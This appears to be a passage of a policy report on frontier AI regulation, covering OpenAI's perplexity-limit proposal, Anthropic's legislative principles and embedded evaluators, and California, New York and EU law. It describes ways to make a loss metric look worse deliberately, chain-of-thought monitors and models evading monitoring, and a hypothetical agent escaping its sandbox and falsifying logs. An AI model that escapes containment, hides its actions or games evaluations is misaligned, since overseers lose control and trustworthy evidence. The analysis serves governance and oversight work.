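Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Developers use different tokenizers, and shorter tokens are usually easier to predict. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* points out that a developer can lower a model's perplexity just by changing the size of its vocabulary.

Suppose model A has an average loss of 0.80 per token and its tokens average 4 bytes, while model B has a loss of 0.65 per token and its tokens average 3 bytes. B has to predict more tokens to cover the same text. Per byte, A's loss is 0.200 (0.80 ÷ 4) and B's is 0.217 (0.65 ÷ 3), so A is the better predictor even though B has the lower loss per token. With a limit of 0.70 per token, B would have to stop and A could continue.

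Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would appear closer to any fixed perplexity limit. Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that OpenAI's essay was not a specific proposal and that the adjustment is easy. The adjustment is easy, since developers can divide the total loss by the number of bytes, and Ivanov made a similar correction for all 19 models. Davidmanheim replies that a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why a rule needs correcting before it is fair.

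OpenAI may need to make the same correction to its own curve. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve does not account for a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Measuring loss per byte does not make results comparable if companies use different texts. OpenAI tests on its private code and Anthropic on its own data. Kaplan therefore notes that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' loss curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Pachocki agrees that comparison is difficult but replies that developers could find transferable methods if they committed to transparency.

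A shared test would have to stay secret, because a model that had seen the text in training could predict it from memory. An independent body could collect new text after each model's training cutoff and run every developer's base model on it. Ivanov used recent text in this way. The independent body would also need access to the probabilities the base model assigns, which companies do not normally give outsiders.

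### Making a model look worse

A capability limit would give developers, who usually want high test scores, a reason to want low ones. Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse while the model stayed just as capable, and that this would cost almost nothing.

Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. If the test contained a Z, the model would give it a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. A subtler version could also work, in which a model gives a probability of e^−100 to one token in every thousand. Each of those tokens has a loss of 100, so they add about 0.1 to the average. A model that would otherwise score 0.68 would score 0.78, even though its other predictions were unchanged.

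An inspector who saw the loss for every token would notice this trick at once. A developer could find less obvious ones, so the inspector would also need the training records and a second test that the developer had not seen. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives unless a developer sabotages it deliberately, but a binding limit would encourage developers to do that.

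### Perplexity compared with other yardsticks

| Yardstick | When a developer can first measure it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts, from the plan | Better algorithms and data |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | Gains from reinforcement learning and tools |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Once the model can take the benchmarks | Abilities that the benchmarks do not cover |
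| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Once the model can attempt the tasks | Dangers that nobody thought to test |

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is the easiest of the four to plan for and probably to check, because large training runs need large data centres. Some laws already use it. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested that level as a rough marker in 2023. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws largely assumed greater ability would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning.

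Perplexity is better in this respect because a more efficient training method lowers it even with the same amount of computation. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus makes this point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing.

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a model's general ability from its results on many benchmarks, adjusted for their difficulty. This puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The index measures finished models, so it includes the gains from reinforcement learning.

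Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the last two years it covers as in the two years before. Growth sped up in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit based on it would have missed most of this acceleration.

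Scores on the index are uncertain enough that a company close to a limit could reasonably dispute whether it had crossed it. Epoch gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. At the frontier trend Ivanov cites, 16.6 points a year, that range equals about five months of progress. Benchmarks also become too easy for newer models, which is one reason Pachocki prefers perplexity.

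Of the four measures, only dangerous-capability evaluations directly concern harm. Pachocki admits that perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about, but replies that improvements in it can lead to entirely new abilities. A developer can therefore treat low perplexity as a reason to pause and examine a model, then use direct tests to find out what the model can do.

Kaplan similarly proposes tracking other measures alongside loss: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would combine these measures with outside auditors working inside companies and a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor. Four days before Kaplan's reply, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic said it preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative.

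The simplest way to combine measures is to apply the limit when a model reaches the threshold on any one of them. With thresholds of 0.89 for loss and 140 for the index score, GPT-4.5 would have reached the first, o1 and o3 the second, and GPT-4o neither. Using more measures means more false alarms, but if the developer could quickly show that its safeguards were good enough, a false alarm would lead only to a review.

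Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects to all limits on the models themselves because researchers would keep finding better methods while a limit held, and the first model trained after it ended could be a very large jump in capability. He would prefer to cap computing power or, failing that, to delay the deployment of new models. A compute cap can also restrict experiments, so fewer improvements would accumulate. It would still have to become stricter over time, as researchers learned to do more with less compute.

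### What OpenAI has not specified

Pachocki has not set the first limit or a date for it, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports. He expects new abilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70 but has not proposed that range as a limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as saying that the proposal also does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

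The milestone matters as much as the limit. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but the new tool would also have to work. A concrete condition might be that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 attempts at serious misbehaviour. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, it would have to catch all of 299 staged attempts (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05). These attempts would also need to resemble what a stronger model might do, which is difficult to arrange before that model exists.

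Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue. If he is right, a first limit applied honestly could last for years, and companies would face growing pressure to accept weaker evidence. Davidmanheim would go further than OpenAI and stop all training until developers agree on the rules.

Other developers have hesitated to accept the proposal. Kaplan wrote that he was eager to work on shared measures, but did not commit Anthropic to a perplexity limit. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief said different companies' scores were not directly comparable. If only some leading developers accepted a limit, those developers would be at a disadvantage. OpenAI has not explained what would happen to a company that refused to join or that crossed the limit after agreeing to it.

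Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They do not say how anyone outside the companies would take part in that decision.

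## Anthropic's five principles and the voluntary commitments around them

On 30 November 2026, a few hours before Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's ideas, Dario Amodei set out an early outline for a US law on frontier AI. Its five principles are risk assessment, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and safety standards that rise with a model's capability. An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic already follows parts of the outline voluntarily and could stop doing so.

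### Why Amodei wants to slow down

The outline follows Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. His worry, which he did not present as a calculation, was that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

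Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. The models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in significant ways, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes that another year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. But a developer that delayed its next model and kept the same people working on making it stronger would gain very little safety.

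The September plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, democratic governments and companies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals can agree to hold back.

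### What the law would require

The five principles would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier. Mynavi News gives the fullest account of what each party would have to do. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) adds that auditors should use simulated cyber attacks to test how well a company protects its model weights.

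| Principle | What the developer must do | When | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the risks of each frontier model and disclose serious incidents | At general release, and also when training or internal use begins | Independent auditors |
| Testing and auditing | Submit its models and security to outside tests | Before release, and during training and internal use | A federal agency or a third party it licenses; the authorities can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk |
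| Embedded evaluators | Give evaluators access close to an employee's | Continuously | The evaluators |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Keep a significantly more capable model away from work on improving its successors | For the first 60 to 90 days or so | An agency that can extend the period |
| Pacing | Meet safety and security standards that match the model's capability | When a model reaches a set capability threshold | The authorities, who can stop training or deployment |

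The first principle would close a gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. A law that applied only to released models would not have covered the prototype behind most of that attack.

The second and fifth principles both let the authorities stop a model, but for different reasons. Suppose a model reaches a threshold for hacking ability while its developer keeps the weights on poorly protected servers. Officials could stop it under the second principle only if they concluded that it posed an unacceptable risk, while under the fifth the missing security would be enough. The fifth principle therefore turns the if-then commitment into law and makes the developer responsible for having the safeguards ready.

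An early outline leaves most of the hard decisions, including where to set the thresholds, to whoever drafts the law. Anthropic had been more specific in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents to a government agency within 15 days. Outside testers would examine four dangers: cyber attack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Amodei compared this to the technical inspections an aircraft must pass before it can fly.

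The 15-day reporting deadline might have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by 26 May, and a team noticed some of the activity around then. If OpenAI had treated it as a serious incident on 26 May, its report would have been due by 10 June, a month before the break-in. But a reporting deadline does little good until someone recognises an incident, and OpenAI's leaders did not recognise this one.

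Mowshowitz supports the first two principles but doubts they are strong enough. The leading companies already test their models and use outside testers, so a law that required only this would change little. He can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. Someone other than the developer would have to decide what a report must contain and whether it is good enough.

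Amodei also wants the federal law to let states set stricter rules in most areas. Companies that complied with the law could still owe damages for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. For example, if a developer passed every required test but ignored an alarm from its own monitors, and its agent then damaged a hospital's computer systems, the developer could still be sued under Amodei's approach.

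### What Anthropic has done itself

Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Lotz, Amodei says the delay is a precaution and was not prompted by a security incident or a credible concern about one. If the security and alignment work has not progressed enough by January, Anthropic will wait longer.

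Deutscher describes this as a pause in developing the model, but smaller-scale research continues. The delay still sets Anthropic back. At the 1.9-fold pace METR estimated, six weeks of progress now equals about 11 weeks at the old rate. Anthropic will lose less than that, because when training starts it can use whatever its researchers discovered during the delay.

The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that handle pretraining, reinforcement learning and the running of finished models, and is moving more than 100 others. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the second group has already moved, but both Mynavi News and Deutscher describe those moves as still to come. La Nación adds that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, though the importance of that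 figure depends on how many of them an attacker could have used.

Anthropic now trains and runs its most sensitive models on computing clusters that few people can access, and it is replacing outside software with its own where it can. It is also reviewing its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning environments, some of which appear to have contributed to recent incidents.

Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The timing made this easier because, according to Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол*, the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, so it had new products to sell when the pause began. Continuing the pause after a competitor releases a better model will be a harder test of Anthropic's intentions.

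### How embedded evaluators work

In an ordinary outside test, evaluators examine a model the developer has chosen to hand over. Embedded evaluators can also watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, and talk to the people making those decisions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes their job as checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments, finding blind spots, and reporting incidents.

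In October, Anthropic gave this kind of access to six METR employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The company encourages its staff to treat the six as colleagues working on alignment risks.

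METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted information.

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. In the lowest of three tiers, an organisation investigates a narrow question and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. In the middle tier, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rules but much wider access.

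The heavy redactions in METR's November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), show why these terms matter. According to the study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. ETV Bharat quotes Sam McCandlish as saying the study was separate from the embedded evaluators' work. The embedded evaluators' terms are better for METR, but how much better depends on the redaction categories. A broad trade-secret category could still let Anthropic remove most of the evidence.

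METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. Despite heavy redactions, it concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders could not have discovered this, and a law that required risk reports but gave nobody access to the underlying data would have left the understatement uncorrected.

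Six people can examine only a small part of a large company's work. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. If Anthropic used 5,000 reinforcement learning environments and each took an evaluator half an hour to check, six people working 40 hours a week on nothing else would need more than ten weeks to check them all.

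Evaluators could check a random sample instead. If they examined 300 environments and found no serious flaw, they could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 in 100 had one. This works only if the evaluators choose the sample and can recognise a flaw. Sampling works less well for rare events, such as one manager's decision to ignore an alarm, so evaluators need to hear from staff as well. Before the agreement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with employees.

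Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the regulator, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation and AI companies choose their own evaluators. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible as the talks continued.

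METR accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they give it free access to their models. In August, METR reported that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It therefore doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it needs Anthropic's permission to keep working there. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no settled way to fund this work and no standards for what evaluators should see. If a regulator assigned the evaluators and collected their fees from developers, an evaluator would be less likely to lose access over a critical report.

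Wider access also creates a security risk. Earlier this year, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and others later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. As a precaution, the six evaluators work separately from METR's other staff, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

### Why voluntary duties are unstable

Amodei uses the term "Race to the Top" for his theory of how good practices can spread without a law. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

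There is some evidence for this. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman promised to admit independent evaluators soon after Amodei did. But admitting a handful of evaluators has little effect on a developer's lead, whereas a promise to stop work can eliminate it, and Anthropic itself gave up a promise of that kind.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the original pledge to pause with regular risk reports and plans for improving safety. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had a serious argument for the change, which was that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may end up developing the most advanced models.

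This reasoning becomes a problem when every company follows it. Anthropic's current firm promise to delay applies only if it has a clear lead or if its competitors all have strong safety measures. Suppose two companies with equally good models, both without strong safety measures, make the same promise. Neither has a lead or a well-protected competitor, so neither has to delay. The promise is therefore weakest in a close race between poorly protected companies, when it would be most useful.

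The six-week delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes do more than it has promised. But in November, less than two months after Amodei called on the industry to slow down, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic went public on 19 November. It had repeatedly warned investors that it would need to balance safety against its commercial interests, and its new shareholders may not always like the balance it chooses.

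Employees can push in the other direction. Amodei's September essay links its call for pacing to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees of AI companies. Companies compete hard for these people, so their views matter, but the letter isn't binding and its signatories can't stop a training run.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has government backing, but it too is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump, who called it "morally binding", signed it on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge by the companies to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee.

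A company could satisfy such a pledge by hiring an auditor that sees very little and publishes only part of what it sees. Anthropic's lowest and highest tiers both involve independent evaluators but protect the public to very different degrees. Amodei accepts that companies need outside rules, and Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

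### Large companies, weak regulators and China

Brivael Le Pogam's complaint that the largest companies would write the rules and shut out their rivals is partly about cost. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up embedded evaluation, or an average of at least $200 million a year. That would be about 40 per cent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold in Anthropic's June framework, but 0.4 per cent for one with revenue of $50 billion. A smaller developer would need to spend far less, since the investment is meant to build a whole field, but the cost of an audit does not fall in proportion to a company's revenue.

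The June thresholds would exempt most start-ups, and a law could charge larger companies more to pay for everyone's evaluators. But such a law should not exempt a company from the safety standards just because it is small, since a stolen model is equally dangerous whoever trained it.

Le Pogam also complains that nobody would control the regulator. This objection is stronger against the power to block a model than against the waiting period. Under Amodei's outline, officials could stop a company from training or using a model even on its own premises. Amodei says they should have to follow clear procedures. It would also help if a licensed tester established the facts, the agency made the decision and a court could review it.

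Officials could also do too little. According to The Indian Express, Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, both oppose a slowdown. An agency under Trump's direction might never block anything. Amodei's proposal to let states go further would limit the damage, because a passive federal agency could not prevent a state from acting.

Other critics fear that China would catch up. Suppose the US lead is nine months, which is consistent with Amodei's estimate. If a law slowed US progress by a quarter and Chinese companies advanced at the old US pace, China would need three years to catch up. If the law halved US progress, China would need 18 months. A moderate slowdown is therefore acceptable for a while, provided that the United States uses the time well.

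Amodei would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and supports three bills for this purpose. He also welcomes a hotline the White House has arranged with China for reporting AI incidents. These aims conflict to some extent. Alberto quotes China's Global Times, which called the September plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". If Chinese officials see pacing as a way to keep them behind, they have less reason to slow down too.

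### Is a slowdown unnecessary, or not enough?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although no law required it to, which supports his view.

His view requires every company to make the right decision every time. Suppose six companies each develop one dangerous model, and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding it back. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one company releases its model is about 47 per cent (1 − 0.9⁶). Common rules would matter most for the company least willing to delay. They would also help the others, which could delay without worrying about losing customers to it.

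Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders make the opposite criticism and are sponsoring a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar as saying "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Building such a system a year later does not make it safe if people cannot control it.

Amodei opposes a halt because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first, expects it to bring great benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes companies can build it safely or how he would discover that he was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would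 not, competition with China is not his main reason for rejecting a pause.

Amodei's fifth principle could have the same effect as a ban. If the law required developers to show that people could control a superintelligent system, and none could do so, the authorities could block such systems indefinitely. However, Casar and Sanders would make the prohibition permanent, while Amodei would let a developer proceed once it met the standard. His approach is better if regulators can set a demanding standard and keep to it for years while companies press them to relax it. A ban would be harder to weaken gradually, but officials would still need a way to recognise a forbidden system before it was finished.

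## California, New York, Illinois and the EU: what the law already requires

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so American developers' legal duties come mainly from the states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has enacted SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, describes all three laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act adds duties for companies that offer their models in the EU.

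### Who the laws cover and what they require

SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting pretraining, reinforcement learning and other later training. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model. If it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

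The law aims to prevent catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

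New York uses the same definitions. In 2026 it replaced its original act with a version much closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the new text, repeats long passages of SB 53 word for word but sets a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections that earlier drafts included, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

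The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), the European Commission can also designate other models, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. A voluntary code of practice gives developers a detailed way to comply with the Act.

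The table compares the duties of a large developer in California, New York and the EU. Illinois law covers the same subjects as California's and New York's, but its deadlines and penalties may differ.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26, if developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Presumed above 10^25; others by designation |
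| Revenue threshold | $500 million for the full duties | $500 million for the full duties | None |
| Filing before training | None | Disclosure statement, and a share of the regulator's costs | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold |
| Publication | Safety framework, reviewed yearly; transparency report by release | The same, with the framework "in detail" | Summary of training content; code signatories also publish summaries of their safety documents where necessary |
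| Testing | Whatever the developer's framework provides | Whatever the developer's framework provides | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests |
| Outside audit | Not required, but the framework must describe the use of third parties | Not required, but the framework must describe the use of third parties | Not required by the Act; the code generally expects outside evaluators |
| Risks from internal use | Summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Code signatories assess risks throughout development and use |
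| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's highest penalty for one violation is $3 million, which a company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about every half hour. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion. The European Commission can also restrict or recall a model, while neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials the power to stop a release because a model is dangerous.

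New York comes closest to requiring a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. However, the statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The state office can ask for more information, but the act doesn't make the filing depend on whether the model is safe.

California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, called Independent Verification Organizations. AB 1405 sets up a registry and independence standards for AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

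### Developers write their own thresholds

SB 53 covers companies based on their computation and revenue, but it lets each company decide which abilities are dangerous enough to require action. A large developer must publish how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before release or extensive internal use. It must then follow what it published. A developer that runs tests twice a year would break the law if it had promised monthly tests, but would comply if it had promised only yearly ones.

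This still goes further than a voluntary policy, because a developer that breaks its own framework can now face a penalty and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But nobody has to approve the change, so the developer can loosen a threshold that has become inconvenient.

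The arrangement also gives companies a reason to make vague promises, since they can more easily be caught breaking precise ones. This may be partly why Anthropic wrote a framework for the California law and kept its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document.

A strong advantage of defining the law's scope by computation and revenue is that a company can know both before training begins, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Any change to the definitions must go through the Legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

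The disadvantage of a compute threshold is that a dangerous model may fall below it. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 do. If those figures include all later training, these models are not frontier models under California or New York law, so the law doesn't require transparency reports for them. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but another company might not.

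Revenue can also be a misleading measure. A start-up that earned $100 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 would not be subject to the full duties until 2028. Before then, it would have to publish a short transparency report for each frontier model, but not a safety framework.

European developers also write much of their own framework. The code of practice asks signatories to define and justify the levels of risk they consider acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), modelled mainly on the code's safety chapter, has placeholder sections for each developer to complete. But European officials can see the justification and act if they find it inadequate.

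### One model from January to August 2027

Suppose a developer with revenue above $500 million starts pretraining a model on 11 January 2027. Its staff begin using the model on 3 May, and customers get it on 16 August. Training the model will take more than 10^26 operations, and the company works partly in New York, sells in Europe and has signed the EU code.

| Step | California | New York | EU |
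|---|---|---|---|
| January: pretraining begins | A published framework, which the company follows | The same, plus a current disclosure statement | Notice to the Commission; under the code, a framework within four weeks of the notice |
| May: internal use begins | Internal review under the framework; any risk assessment summarised in the next quarterly filing | The same | Usually no new filing; code signatories continue to assess risk |
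| August: public release | Transparency report, including the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The same | Evaluations, adversarial tests and adequate security; summary of training content; under the code, a report on the model to the EU's AI Office |

In January, none of the laws requires the company to show that the training run is safe. The company can begin the run once it has completed the required documents. The EU notice may be due earlier than the table shows, because a company planning a run of this size already knows that the run will exceed 10^25 operations.

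The duties are surprisingly weak in May, while the model is in internal use, given that several of the past year's problems appeared during such use. Both states define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so use by the developer's own staff does not require a transparency report. If the company files its summaries at the end of each quarter, California would first learn of a May risk assessment around 30 June, after eight weeks of internal use. The EU's main duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and purely internal use often doesn't count as doing so.

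In August, the developer publishes its first report on this particular model. A company can put the required information in an ordinary system card, as most leading developers already do. California and New York let companies publish the report on the day they release the model, so outsiders can criticise it but have no time to act on it before the release.

### What an incident in May would trigger

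Suppose the company discovers on 10 May that an agent has broken out of its sandbox and copied files from another business. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $5 million. The two state laws may not require the company to report this, even though most people would call it a serious incident.

Both laws recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
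- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to produce such deception does not count.

The break-in fits none of the first three. It would fit the fourth if, for instance, the agent had falsified its logs to hide what it was doing and the company concluded that this increased the risk of catastrophe. The New York report would then be due by 13 May and the California report by 25 May. If someone's life were in immediate danger, the company would have to inform a suitable authority by 11 May.

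A code signatory would probably have to report sooner to the EU than to California. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which would make the deadline 15 May. It allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. Signatories agree to report such incidents throughout a model's life, although it may be less clear how strictly the Commission can enforce this before release.

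California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the company determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A company whose staff had seen the evidence but failed to understand it would find it harder in New York than in California to argue that the deadline had not started to run. Something close to this happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

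California deliberately narrowed its definition of an incident when it amended SB 53, limiting certain kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. This spares officials many reports of minor failures, but it also leaves out most near misses, from which developers could learn before anyone gets hurt.

Even a report that reaches the state might not help the business the agent broke into, because neither law requires the developer to tell the victim, though data-breach laws might. Both laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California and New York will publish only anonymised totals once a year, so the May incident might not appear publicly until January 2028, and then only as part of a total.

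Governor Gavin Newsom has already sought expert advice on changes. His executive order of 18 September, described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, set a deadline of 16 November for recommendations on extending incident reports to loss-of-control events. The experts also had to consider placing auditors inside frontier companies, having auditors verify safety frameworks and risk assessments, and creating a government-verified "kill switch".

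### Carnegie's study of SB 53

The fullest study of how California is implementing SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. It describes an arrangement in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, because developers have most of the expertise. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. The arrangement's main purpose is to produce evidence for later laws.

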